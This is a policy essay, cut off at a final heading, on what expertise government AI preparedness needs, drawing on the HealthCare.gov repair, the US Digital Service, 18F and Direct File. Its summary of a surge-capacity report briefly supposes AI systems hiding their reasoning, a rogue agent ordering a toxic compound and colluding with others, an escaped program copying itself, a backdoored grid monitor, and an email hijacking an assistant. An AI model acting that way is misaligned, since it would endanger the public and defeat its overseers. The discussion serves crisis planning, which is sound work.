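# What Expertise AI Preparedness Needs: Evidence from Technologist-Led Government Reform

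## AI preparedness and the kinds of expertise it may need

AI preparedness is the work of foreseeing, detecting, limiting and responding to serious harm from advanced AI. A government that takes on this work has to decide whom to hire and, separately, whom to put in charge. It can hire hundreds of machine-learning engineers and put them under a lawyer, or it can put one engineer in charge of thousands of career officials.

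In October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as White House "AI czar". According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton leads a new group that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. The short biography in ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) also lists a private career in law, business and academia. The post therefore went to a lawyer and regulator rather than a technologist, meaning a person whose main skill is building or running software, data or AI systems.

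Whether that was sensible depends on how much of the work requires domain expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem itself, such as benefits law, disease control, cyber defence or cryptography, including how it works in practice. It can take many years to acquire. In *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, Pahlka (2024) told a Senate committee about a claims processor in California's unemployment insurance system who, after 17 years at the agency, kept calling himself "the new guy" because he was still learning the job. The regulations were nearly 10,000 pages long.

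### What the work consists of

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides preparedness into detecting, preventing and responding to AI-related threats to national security. In practice, the work divides further into six tasks, done by quite different people.

Testing models is the most technical part of AI preparedness. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might check whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can break into a simulated company network or coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Engineers build and run the test, but the score means little until a virologist or network security specialist can say which results would be alarming.

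Somebody then has to assess the threat by judging who would want the capability, who already has it by other means, and how soon they could use it. Intelligence analysts do this every day, but it is work most software engineers never do. Securing systems is close to ordinary security engineering. It covers the model's weights, which are a file of learned numbers that a thief could copy, and any power grid or payment system into which an operator has built AI.

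Planning a response means deciding in advance who calls whom and who may order a system shut down. Wasil and colleagues suggest working out what a government would need to know and be able to do in an emergency, for example where the major data centres are and how to shut one down quickly. AI companies also plan for their worst cases, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

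Lawyers and inspectors do most of the work of writing and enforcing rules, but they cannot do all of it. In October 2023 Ganesh Sitaraman and Ramsay Eyre, of Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, pointed out that American regulators of competition, consumer products and credit claimed authority over AI under existing law. Those regulators would face technical questions that few of their staff could answer, such as whether a designer can correct a particular bias in an algorithm.

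The remaining task is to keep services running while the systems behind them are broken, under attack or switched off. This is the job of programme agencies, the public bodies legally responsible for running services. A benefits office or water authority may employ no AI specialists and still have to deal with most of the consequences.

### Eight kinds of AI security specialist

In November 2025 the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report with a detailed list of the technical people a government might want. Surge capacity is the ability to bring extra experts into government within days or weeks of a crisis. The report sorts "AI security talent" into eight categories and describes seven crisis scenarios, noting which categories each one would require. The examples below come from those scenarios, except the one for application-layer security.

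| Category | What these people do | A plain example | Scenarios that require them (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand and control AI systems | Find out why a military warning system has learned to hide its reasoning | 6 |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test models, look for weaknesses, investigate incidents | Judge how dangerous a stolen model is once hackers have posted it online | 7 |
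| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several AI systems interact | Check whether a rogue AI agent at a drug company was working with others | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware implementation and monitoring | Track computing use, roll systems back, shut them down | Hunt for copies of an escaped spying program on rented computers | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Protect models against attack and remove tampering | Remove a hidden trigger from the AI that guards a power grid | 4 |
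| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Protect the products built on a model | Stop an email with hidden instructions from hijacking an official's AI assistant | 0 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace where data came from and whether someone corrupted it | Establish how a model pieced together secret satellite details from public sources | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check safeguards against official standards | Review a company's controls after its model helped someone make a pathogen | 1 |

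LawAI offers the list as a starting point that agencies should revise. An appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, for people who harden data centres and control access to model weights. Application-layer specialists appear in none of the scenarios, although their job includes stopping jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its own safeguards) and one scenario begins with a jailbreak. The counts should also be read with some caution, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which AI specialists could help substantially. They give an idea of which specialists would work together, but not of how often a real emergency would depend on technical skill.

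LawAI also limits the list to technical roles for responding to crises rather than preventing them. It expects real teams to include specialists in fields such as biosecurity, chemical defence or financial crime, along with people who know how agencies work together in an emergency. The eight categories exclude emergency managers, lawyers and programme agency staff.

One of the longer scenarios shows how much would depend on experts outside AI. Several American grid operators share an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate just after a hostile state has invaded a US ally, but the system keeps reporting that nothing is wrong. AI specialists can search the model for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. Meanwhile, the operators must quickly decide whether to leave a possibly compromised system running or go back to their older separate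 systems and lose the shared view of attacks across the grid. That decision depends on knowledge that even an excellent analysis of the model would not provide. Grid engineers know what a blackout would do to hospitals and pumping stations, emergency managers know what local services could cope with, and lawyers know who may give the order.

In the drug company scenario, an AI agent tries to have outside suppliers make a toxic compound. An employee catches the attempt by noticing odd purchases, using ordinary domain expertise rather than an AI evaluation.

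People with deep knowledge of both AI and a second field would help most, but LawAI's interviewees called them exceedingly rare. Specialists in only one field need someone to translate between them, and building a shared technical language usually takes far longer than a crisis lasts. LawAI also concluded from its interviews that outsiders on short appointments find it hard to lead, manage projects or run hiring, so established staff may have to learn enough about AI to do these jobs themselves.

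### The case for more technologists

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described government's shortage of AI expertise bluntly on the television programme *Meet the Press* in May 2023: "There's no one in the government that can get it right." He wanted the industry to set the limits on AI, as Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023) reported, and was not asking government to recruit.

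Schmidt's premise can just as well support the opposite conclusion. If only the companies understand their models, officials have to rely on a company to tell them whether its model is safe, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. A government that wants to check needs its own experts. Sitaraman and Eyre, who quoted him at length, thought the claim bordered on hyperbole, because several federal offices already employed technologists who knew machine learning well. They thought the problem was that the government had far too few of these technologists and that their offices did not always coordinate.

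*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. His best evidence is the electricity shortage that the AI boom has run into. He argues that a small office could have predicted the shortage years earlier by tracking the growth in developers' use of computing and extending the trend. Government had neither the staff nor the mandate to do this. He adds that private expertise cannot replace government expertise, because only government can compare information across classified sources or comprehensively test AI systems for abilities that matter to national security. He says pay caps and slow hiring keep experts out of government.

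The electricity example is a good one, but it calls for more than technologists' expertise. A forecaster who followed computing trends could have estimated how much power AI developers would want. Someone from the electricity sector would still have been needed to judge how long new plants and lines take to build and whether the shortfall would be serious.

Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told the Senate committee in January 2024 that the shortage arose because, from the 1960s onwards, leaders of both parties mistakenly treated digital technology as something to buy, like pens or vehicles. The government developed elaborate expertise in purchasing and hardly any in software. This suggests the shortage can be fixed, since a government that mastered its own procurement rules can master another difficult subject if it chooses to. Pahlka recommends bringing in more of the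 right people and putting fewer burdens on them. A skilled recruit who spends most of a government career fighting administrative battles achieves only a fraction of what they could have for the public.

Her testimony is about public services, and she left it to safety experts to decide how far to constrain AI. Applying her testimony to AI preparedness is an extrapolation she did not make. The broader worry about capacity remains, however. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from late October, called for government to rebuild its expertise immediately.

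### The case against deferring to them

Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, makes the opposing case in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. He agrees that most public bodies have too little technical capacity, but objects that officials had placed technologists at the top, often to the exclusion of everyone else. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, he counted 22 members who were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives, and four from non-technical backgrounds. Yet AI affects medicine, labour markets, copyright and schooling, and a person who understands how a model works has no special authority on any of these.

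Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force on a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and training tools for researchers and students. Congress commissioned the study in 2020 and required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts in AI or related fields. The Biden administration later added an economist and a non-technical policy expert in supporting roles. The project grew out of an economic concern that the cost of computing shuts out anyone who does not work for a large technology company. Most of the 104-page final report covered how to administer and operate the resource, and only two paragraphs examined the problem it was meant to solve. He also cites market research suggesting that computing was not a substantial barrier to entry in most cases. If so, the engineers had carefully designed a solution to a minor problem.

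That last claim dates from 2023 and seems the weakest part, but the example holds without it, since two paragraphs could not have settled the matter either way. The example is limited mainly by the lack of a comparison, because nobody knows what a task force led by economists would have produced. Mittelsteadt himself says that the task force did not fail and that the resource may still be a good idea.

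Carol Kuntz makes a related argument about war in *Help Wanted*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An algorithm trained on data about Russian tanks could recognise enemy tanks very accurately, but if a member of the American coalition also drove Russian tanks, the same algorithm would direct soldiers to target their own allies. A software engineer has no particular reason to know which tanks the ally drives, but an officer planning the operation does. Kuntz wants structured tools, such as decision trees and dashboards, to draw out and reconcile what each group knows before the armed forces adopt an algorithm.

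The two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. Pahlka asks for a workforce that understands existing systems and policy goals as well as the technology, a position Mittelsteadt could accept. The camps disagree about who should lead. Mahmood supports the US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years under managers from the private sector rather than career officials. Mittelsteadt would spread leadership across many fields and train existing officials to understand AI. They differ on whether government is more likely to miss a danger because nobody involved understands the models, or to solve the wrong problem because only technical experts are involved. Both mistakes are plausible, and a few hand-picked examples are not enough to show which is more common.

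### What earlier reform units can show

Technologist-led government units offer a larger body of experience. Several governments have set up such units since 2010 to improve other bodies' work, and technologists lead and largely staff them. The best known are the US Digital Service, the UK Government Digital Service and the Department of Government Efficiency. Some units sent embedded teams, outsiders who work inside a programme agency alongside its own staff. Many relied on term appointments, government jobs for a fixed period, often two years, sometimes called tours of duty. The US Digital Service hired people for two years with the option of two more.

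These units are relevant because governments preparing for AI harm are copying them. Sitaraman and Eyre proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service modeled on the Digital Service, and the Tech Force hires people for the same short terms. The recruits come from much the same companies and join the same agencies, with the same procurement rules and career staff. Enough time has also passed to see the earlier units' results.

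The analogy has a serious weakness, though, because most of the units repaired services that already existed. Sitaraman and Eyre repeat a summary by Erie Meyer, a co-founder of the US Digital Service, that the unit's role was to "fix it" while the agencies "own it". A team fixing a benefits website knows what the site is for, because the law sets out who should receive what. It can watch people try to use the site and see the same day whether a change worked. If the change made things worse, the team can usually undo it.

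AI preparedness mostly concerns events that may never have happened before, so there are no users to watch. Preventing a disaster can look the same as facing a danger that was never real, so a poor team may go years without finding out that it is poor. An attacker may also adapt to whatever the team builds. LawAI concedes that real emergencies may fall outside all of its scenarios. Wasil and colleagues look to counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where governments already prepare for threats whose details or likelihood they cannot know.

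The analogy holds better for some tasks than for others. Keeping services running and much of the work of securing systems are close to what the reform units did, so their record should apply fairly well to those tasks. It is much less informative about judging threats or planning for an unprecedented crisis. Whatever the task, the record is probably informative about relations between outsiders and the institutions they join, since those relations depend more on budgets, legal duties and trust than on what the software does.

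Four questions can be put to all of these cases, and to the bodies that now work on AI itself:

1. Was the problem well specified? The research resource task force had a clear product and a sketchy problem. It matters who wrote the specification, and whether anyone checked it against the way the service or threat actually worked.

2. Who held authority? A technologist may advise an agency, run a team inside it, or command its staff and systems. Job titles are a poor guide. It is more useful to know who could sign a contract, stop a launch or open a database, and who had to answer for the result.

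3. Did people who knew the domain shape decisions? Inviting them to meetings is not enough. The best evidence is a plan that changed because a claims officer or an epidemiologist objected to it, or a plan that went ahead unchanged and failed in the way they had predicted.

4. What lasted after the technologists left? Under term appointments nearly everyone leaves. They may leave behind working software, permanent staff who can maintain it, a new way of hiring, or very little. For AI preparedness this may matter more than it did for websites, because the emergency could come years after the people who planned for it have gone back to their old jobs.

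## The repair of HealthCare.gov, 2013 to 2015

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most American states buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. It broke down within hours of opening on 1 October 2013. A small group of outside engineers joined the repair, and two months after opening the site worked for most users. The White House founded the US Digital Service in August 2014. *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov*, by the US Digital Service, presents the repair as proof of what small teams of talented technologists can do for government.

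The fullest account is a case study released in February 2016 by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The office interviewed 86 officials, employees and contractors and traced the project from March 2010 to February 2015.

### What the site had to do

The law required every state to have a working insurance marketplace by 1 January 2014, and the federal government had to run one for any state that declined to run its own. In the first year, 36 states used the federal site. The agency in charge of the programme was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public insurance schemes for older and poorer Americans.

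A visitor first created an account and proved their identity. The site checked their income and other details against records at agencies such as the tax authority. It used the results to work out whether the person qualified for a subsidy or for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. It then showed the plans on sale and sent the person's choice to the insurer. A fault at any step held up everyone who had reached it.

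On the first day 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times the number CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The account system was the first bottleneck. QSSI, the contractor that built it, had not known that every visitor would have to pass through it.

The main software behind the blockage had worse faults. Some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two should have been enough, and the returned records were about ten times the ideal size. Extra servers alone could not have fixed this. The federal government also shut down the same morning because its funding had lapsed, and key CMS offices had about a third of their usual staff for 16 days.

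### Why it failed

HHS OIG considered the lack of a clear leader the most serious cause. Nobody below the head of CMS was responsible for the whole project. When investigators asked who had led it, staff named four different divisions, and several named posts that had been vacant. In late 2011, the US chief information officer had recommended appointing a single chief executive. CMS gave the job to its chief operating officer in early 2013 but never formally announced it, though staff later said that "the group sort of knew."

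Policy work took up much of the time meant for building the site. Some officials had expected as few as eight states to use the federal site, and CMS did not know the real number until early 2013. Regulations slowed while the Supreme Court considered a challenge to the law, which it upheld in June 2012. CMS was still settling rules on required benefits in February 2013. Policy staff and technical staff worked in separate divisions, and late decisions reached the programmers as changes to software they had already started writing. One late decision was whether every family member had to prove their identity or only one.

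CMS also managed its contracts badly. A separate review, HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace*, counted 60 contracts with 33 companies and found no overall plan for them. CMS invited bids for the core system only from 16 companies it had already approved. Four replied, and CMS judged one bid, from CGI Federal, technically acceptable. The contract covered the company's costs plus a fixed fee, so the government carried the risk of overruns. CMS employees with no authority to change the contract then kept adding work to it, which led to a $28 million overrun. No company was responsible for making the parts of the system work together, because CMS's technical leaders thought they were doing that themselves.

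CMS received 18 written warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013, but one consultancy's technical reviews went only to technical staff and another's recommendations went only to senior officials. Ruth Ann Dorrill, who led HHS OIG's study of the project, said in the agency's podcast interview *HealthCare.gov* that nobody received all 18. As the problems grew, technical staff became reluctant to report them, partly because they still expected to succeed. In 2013, CMS's leaders never formally discussed delaying the launch. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the October launch, but it required only that coverage begin in January.

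### Engineering or management?

Some of these were plainly engineering failures. CGI Federal's programmers changed code without recording the changes or checking what else they affected, and some worked from outdated versions. Few people at CGI Federal or CMS had experience with the database product that CMS told the company to use. CGI Federal warned CMS about this but never hired enough specialists. QSSI used the same product for its part of the site, hired enough people who knew it, and did not report the same trouble. Specialists were available, but CMS did not make sure that its main contractor hired enough of them.

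CMS also left out many of its own experts. Only 51 of its technical staff were working on the site in July 2013, and it moved another 60 from other projects about two months before the launch. Its chief technology officer and most of its information technology office had taken no part. In April, outside reviewers had listed poor capacity planning among the project's top ten risks.

This suggests that CMS lacked management more than it lacked engineers. In Senate testimony titled *HealthCare.gov*, Bliss (2016), an assistant inspector general, blamed avoidable organisational missteps as well as technology. One CMS official told HHS OIG that the agency had needed "an organizational surge", not a technological one.

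However, HHS OIG also found that officials without a technical background struggled to judge how serious the faults were. A month before the launch, CMS's leaders asked for a live demonstration of the insurance application, and CGI Federal showed them still images. The leaders did not take this as a sign that the project was in trouble, but an experienced engineer with the power to stop the launch might well have. If so, the missing expertise was technical after all, but it was missing among the project's leaders, and hiring more programmers would not have supplied it.

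### How the repair worked

Smith (2023), one of the engineers, dates the start of the repair to a meeting outside the West Wing early on Friday 18 October. Todd Park, the US chief technology officer, had chosen the group's seven members, including Mikey Dickerson, who joined by speakerphone later that day. Three of the seven already worked for the government, and all had worked for start-ups or large technology companies. According to Time's *Obama's Trauma Team*, Smith had been deputy director of the Democratic National Committee's technology operation. Gabriel Burt was chief technology officer of Civis Analytics, a Chicago firm that employed technologists from President Obama's 2012 campaign.

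On 22 October the department put Jeffrey Zients, a well-known federal manager, in charge of the repair. Two days later CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator, responsible for coordinating everyone's technical work. The outside engineers had no formal authority over the site. They largely volunteered their time, although QSSI paid them by the hour because of employment rules.

At first, the team could not see what was wrong. Time reported that the people running the site had no dashboard that would let them quickly measure what it was doing. One engineer recalled that they often learned about outages from CNN. CMS bought monitoring tools and moved the work, which had been spread across several contractors' offices, into one command centre in Maryland.

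Staff from every part of the project met there twice a day. Time printed the rules that Dickerson posted on the wall. The meetings were for solving problems, not assigning blame. The person who knew most about an issue should speak, whatever their rank, and the team should concentrate on whatever would hurt the site in the next day or two. A CMS board that approved software changes had often cancelled its meetings before the launch. It now met every day and put the most useful fixes first.

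CMS and the outside team decided to repair the existing code, because starting again would have taken too long and its developers were willing to help. CMS also hired separate developers to build replacements for the account system, the application form and the plan comparison tool, in case the originals failed again.

One group of engineers worked on speed and capacity and another on defects. Managers assigned people by skill, whether they worked for CMS or for a contractor, which CMS called a "badgeless" culture. Policy staff worked alongside the engineers and explained what the software should have done when an applicant got an error message. Call centres passed on the problems that customers reported. Zients could add as many people as he liked, but this helped only up to a point because, as Time explained, ten programmers cannot finish one programmer's ten-day job in a day.

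### The results and the cost

The figures for errors and response times below come from CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013), and the rest from HHS OIG.

| Measure | Before the repair | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the site was working | 42% (early November 2013) | Over 90% (end of November 2013) |
| Pages that failed or timed out | Over 6% (October 2013) | Under 1% (end of November 2013) |
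| Average response time | 8 seconds (late October 2013) | Under 1 second (end of November 2013) |
| Simultaneous users | Outages with 250,000 (1 October 2013) | Over 35,000 without crashing (December 2013); capacity for 250,000 (winter 2014–15) |
| People who had chosen a plan | 6 (1 October 2013) | 1.2 million (28 December 2013); 5.4 million (end of first enrolment period) |

In December 2013, CMS claimed that the site's capacity had risen to 50,000 users, which matched its original plan but was only a fifth of launch-day demand. When too many people arrived, the site held some of them in an online waiting room. At a briefing on 1 December, CMS said that about 80% of users could complete the online process, according to MDedge's *Feds make significant progress on HealthCare.gov*.

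Enrolment is a weaker measure of the engineers' work than uptime because people could also apply by phone, on paper or with a trained helper. CMS reported having more than 11,000 call centre staff in *A Better HealthCare.gov and Improved Enrollment Experience* (2013). It also gave people nine extra days to sign up for coverage starting in January.

The estimated value of six key contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, and CGI Federal's share rose from $58 million to $207 million. Some of the increase paid for new requirements and some for contractors to correct defects. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture in January 2014. Many CMS employees were exhausted by then, and some left the agency or moved to other work because of the strain.

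### Who fixed it

HHS OIG attributes the repair to agency staff, contractors and outsiders working together, and to the new link between policy and technical work. The popular account instead credits a few engineers. The Benton Institute's *The Secret Startup That Saved the Worst Website in America*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, describes a group of Silicon Valley developers who rescued the site from disorganised contractors and bureaucratic mismanagement.

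The engineers' recollections mostly support HHS OIG's account. In *Rescuing HealthCare.gov*, Smith describes working alongside the contractors and agencies that had built the site. *Time* found that the contractors' engineers were embarrassed and wanted to fix the site, although Park's group had expected them to be hostile.

The outsiders still made a difference. Agency and contractor staff had been trying to repair the site since 1 October, and Dorrill called those first weeks "a bit chaotic". The people HHS OIG interviewed credited the discipline that the new leaders and engineers brought. Most of them were officials or contractors, who might be expected to prefer a story of shared success, so their praise is some evidence that the outsiders helped.

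It is hard to divide the credit more precisely because several changes that might each have improved the site came within about a week. The government shutdown ended on 16 October, and CMS staff could return to work. Park's group met on 18 October, Zients took over on 22 October, and QSSI became systems integrator on 24 October.

The second enrolment period, which opened in November 2014, is better evidence for the value of organisation. CMS started planning the day after the first period closed and cut about half the features its managers had asked for. It hired a chief executive for the marketplace and banned changes to the code after 7 October, except to fix problems found in testing. It also set up an office to pass information between the policy, technical and communications teams. The new application form had at most 16 pages, down from 72. The site had no system outage during the period.

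Technical skill still mattered in that second year. CMS hired a permanent team of site reliability engineers, who keep services running, and a group of mostly younger designers and developers stayed on after others from the original surge had left.

### Why this was a favourable case

Congress was still fighting over the law, but everyone in the command centre agreed on what the site was for. The failure had been obvious within hours of launch, and the team could soon use new monitoring tools to tell whether a fix had worked. CMS had also finished most of the policy work that had delayed the site's development, so an engineer who was unsure what the rules required could ask someone in the same room.

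Data Center Knowledge reported a talk in which Dickerson said the site was so broken that basic good practice could make a huge difference. The team also had the president's attention and nearly unlimited resources, and it faced no attacker who adapted to each repair.

Progress was much slower on faults that the public could not see. In February 2014 the marketplace could not resolve about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which it had been unable to verify an applicant's details against government records. The automated system for paying insurers was still incomplete in early 2016, and CMS could not confirm that individual payments made under its interim manual process were accurate. Many of the faults that matter in AI preparedness are likely to stay hidden in the same way.

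## The US Digital Service and 18F, 2014 to 2025

The repair of HealthCare.gov depended on borrowed engineers and a president's full attention. In 2014 the Obama administration set up two standing teams that could bring similar skills to other agencies. 18F, named after its address at 1800 F Street, opened in March inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and office space for other federal agencies. The US Digital Service (USDS) followed in August inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. Both recruited from technology companies, and people often confused them, but their funding and authority came from different sources, which explains much of 18F's later trouble.

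### Two designs

Eaves and Hartley (2025), in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, compare the Digital Service to the Marine Corps and 18F to the Peace Corps. Hartley co-founded 18F. The Digital Service worked on troubled projects with White House backing, usually on request but sometimes uninvited. Its embedded teams stayed from two weeks, for a diagnosis, to many months, according to USDS's *High Priority Projects*. 18F worked only with agencies that asked for its help, tended to join projects earlier, and charged by the hour.

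The 18F figures below come from the GSA inspector general's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). The staff and budget figures for the Digital Service come from two articles in the trade publication Nextgov, *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) and *Dickerson to Congress* (2017).

| | US Digital Service | 18F |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Office of Management and Budget | General Services Administration |
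| Staff | About 100 (November 2015) | 33 (April 2014); 201 (March 2016) |
| Hiring | Special rules for technical experts, without open competition | The same; about 80% of staff were in the top two ordinary pay grades |
| Terms | Two years, with an option of two more | The same; 93% of staff had term appointments |
| Money | Annual funding from Congress ($14 million in 2016) | Advances from a GSA fund, which it had to repay out of fees of up to $205 an hour |
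| Source of authority | A White House decision and the agency's cooperation | GSA orders, and a signed agreement with each client |

GSA paid for 18F out of its Acquisition Services Fund, a pool of fees that agencies pay GSA for purchases. GSA's leaders chose this fund because they wanted funding that would last through changes of administration. In return, 18F had to recover all its costs.

The Digital Service could choose projects without first finding a client willing to pay. Its top criterion, according to USDS's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016), was what would do the most good for the people in greatest need. However, it had no general power to order an agency to change anything.

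### Automating Medicaid renewals

For three years during the pandemic, people stayed on Medicaid without the usual yearly eligibility check. That protection ended on 31 March 2023. States then had to recheck more than 90 million people, with fewer staff and with renewal software that had gone unused. Officials had estimated that more than 7 million eligible people might lose coverage because of undelivered letters, long forms and system errors. Kropp, Mann and colleagues (2024) took part in the Digital Service's response and describe it in *Unveiling the Human Experience of Medicaid Renewals*.

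Federal rules already required states to try renewing each person's coverage automatically, using data they could reach, such as wage records, and to send a form only if that failed. The form can run to more than a dozen pages. Luke Farrell, the project's product lead, reports in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* that in July 2023 Pennsylvania renewed under 5% of people automatically and Oregon 86%. He noticed that states with similar written policies got very different results, and the team suspected the software was the cause.

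The team had four designers, four engineers and two product managers. It worked with CMS to choose eight states based on need, likely impact and capacity to accept help. Those states had more than 40% of the country's Medicaid enrollees. For each state, the team prepared for a few weeks, spent a week on site, and then helped with the changes for up to a month.

On site, the team put policy directors, IT staff, caseworkers and the state's software contractor in the same room and went through the renewal rules as the software applied them. It also charted where people dropped out of the process. These sessions exposed mistakes that nobody had had time to look for. The software multiplied people's quarterly income by 12, which overstated their annual income threefold, and it refused children because their parents did not qualify.

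State staff supplied most of the domain expertise. Caseworkers knew which errors they had to override by hand, and policy staff knew what each rule was supposed to achieve. Community groups that help people apply explained which letters and forms confused applicants. Because the team had so little time, it relied on these groups instead of interviewing enrollees.

The engineers helped most in dealing with contractors. Few states employed anyone who could challenge a contractor's claim that a change was impossible, and with engineers involved, some changes took days instead of months. Hawaii's deputy Medicaid director said that the state made one change within two weeks and that its automatic renewal rate rose by 15% the next month. The USDS team had no authority over the states, which remained responsible for their decisions, and its *Medicaid Renewals Playbook* was only advisory.

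Working across many states also helped the team and CMS find a common error that a single state might have thought was unique to its own system. Systems in 29 states had wrongly ended coverage for more than 400,000 children and families, who then got it back, according to USDS's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers*.

Kropp and colleagues estimate that the work led to 5 million extra automatic renewals in 2024 and saved about 2 million hours. They concede that their before-and-after comparison does not account for other changes the states were making, which matters because the administration was urging every state to automate more.

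A November 2025 study in Health Affairs is stronger evidence. It compared four of the eight states with states that had not had the team's help, adjusting for each state's policies and trends. Relative to the other states, automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and overall renewals by 7.7 points, while denials for paperwork reasons fell by 8.3 points. Farrell is one of the study's five authors, according to the Ford School's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials*. The states had also volunteered and been judged able to use the help, so a state picked at random might have gained less. Even allowing generously for both of these limitations, this is a large effect for ten people.

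Automation alone might not have done the same. *Variation in Procedural Denials of Medicaid Eligibility Across States* found no significant difference in paperwork denials between states that automated most renewals and states that automated few, using 2019 data from 13 states. Thirteen states are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the team's experience that much of the gain came from correcting what the software did.

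The corrections should keep working in the states' systems. But the team that made them is gone, and a 2025 law requires states to introduce work requirements and, by January 2027, to recheck many enrollees' eligibility every six months. States will have to write and test the new rules in the same kind of software. Some are well placed to do this. Arizona, for example, renewed 82% of its enrollees automatically in 2024, according to StateScoop. The states that needed the team most are probably the least ready.

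### Direct File

Direct File let people with simple taxes file a federal return for free on a government website. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to study the idea. After the study came out in May 2023, the Treasury Department directed the IRS to build a pilot. The IRS assembled tax experts, engineers and strategists from across government, and the Digital Service worked on the pilot at no cost to the agency. Mina Hsiang, then head of the Digital Service, told FedScoop that her staff had contributed technical expertise, user research and product management. 18F staff also helped build it.

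Starting in January 2024, the team gradually opened the site to taxpayers in 12 states. According to USDS's *Filing taxes for free with IRS' Direct File*, trained support staff handled 38,600 contacts with taxpayers and worked with the developers, who made more than 1,000 changes and released a new version every week. In *Direct File* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged the pilot a success.

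The figures below come mainly from Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels* and Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
| Eligible taxpayers | 15.4 million | 32.2 million |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of eligible taxpayers who used it | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Cost | $24.6 million | $41 million |
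| Cost per return | $176 | $137 |
| Users who rated it excellent or above average | 90% | 94% |

The satisfaction scores somewhat overstate satisfaction with the service, because the 2025 survey left out people who started a return and gave up. The usage figures are harder to interpret. The Treasury Department (2025) pointed out that Direct File handled less than 0.5% of all returns, at a high cost. The Economic Security Project replied that 2025 was a misleading year, because before the election the Direct File team had projected between 900,000 and 3.7 million users.

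The cost of Direct File is also in dispute. A Treasury inspector general later put actual spending for fiscal 2025 at $16.2 million, against an IRS estimate of $61.2 million, according to Accounting Today's *IRS overestimated Direct File costs before ending program*. The lower figure works out to about $55 per return, but it leaves out staff on loan.

The administration ended Direct File in November 2025. The Treasury secretary said it "wasn't used very much" and that private companies could do better, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Says Direct File Won't Be Around for 2026 Tax Filing Season* (2025). National Taxpayers Union's *A better way forward on tax filing* also objected to a conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the closure a giveaway to tax preparation companies. Danny Werfel, the IRS commissioner who launched the service, told Route Fifty that the debate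 was "not about whether the product worked well or not".

Werfel seems right about that. The disagreement was over whether the state should compete with companies that sell tax software, and good engineering could not resolve it. The 2022 law had required only a study, so the programme had no legal mandate. In 2026 a group of Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme.

### What 18F did well

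18F began by building websites and apps for agencies. By mid-2016 its director, Aaron Snow, hoped it would eventually stop building them and help agencies buy and build technology themselves. This was the more ambitious goal because the federal government buys most of its software. 18F advised the Social Security Administration on how to buy a new disability case system in stages. It drafted a federal request for bids for a child welfare data system, and it built CALC, a tool that lets contracting officers compare what other agencies pay for the same kind of work. Eaves and Hartley say CALC has saved hundreds of millions of dollars but do not explain the figure.

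Eaves and Hartley also describe how 18F made its work reusable by other agencies. When it met the same problem at several agencies, it would publish a guide, and sometimes it went on to build a shared product. The best known is the US Web Design System, a set of design rules and ready-made code for federal websites. Another, Federalist, let agencies launch simple sites that already met federal security and accessibility rules. Meeting those rules separately could cost an agency $3 million or more, even for a single page.

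GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) found that 23 of the 26 client project managers who answered a survey about 18F were satisfied with the work, as were all nine who answered about the Digital Service. 18F's clients had chosen to hire it, which biases the result in its favour, but they were also paying, so they had good reason to complain if the work was poor. 18F's *GAO report shows satisfied customers, areas for improvement* (2016) treated the survey as solid evidence that the team was on the right track.

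### 18F's money

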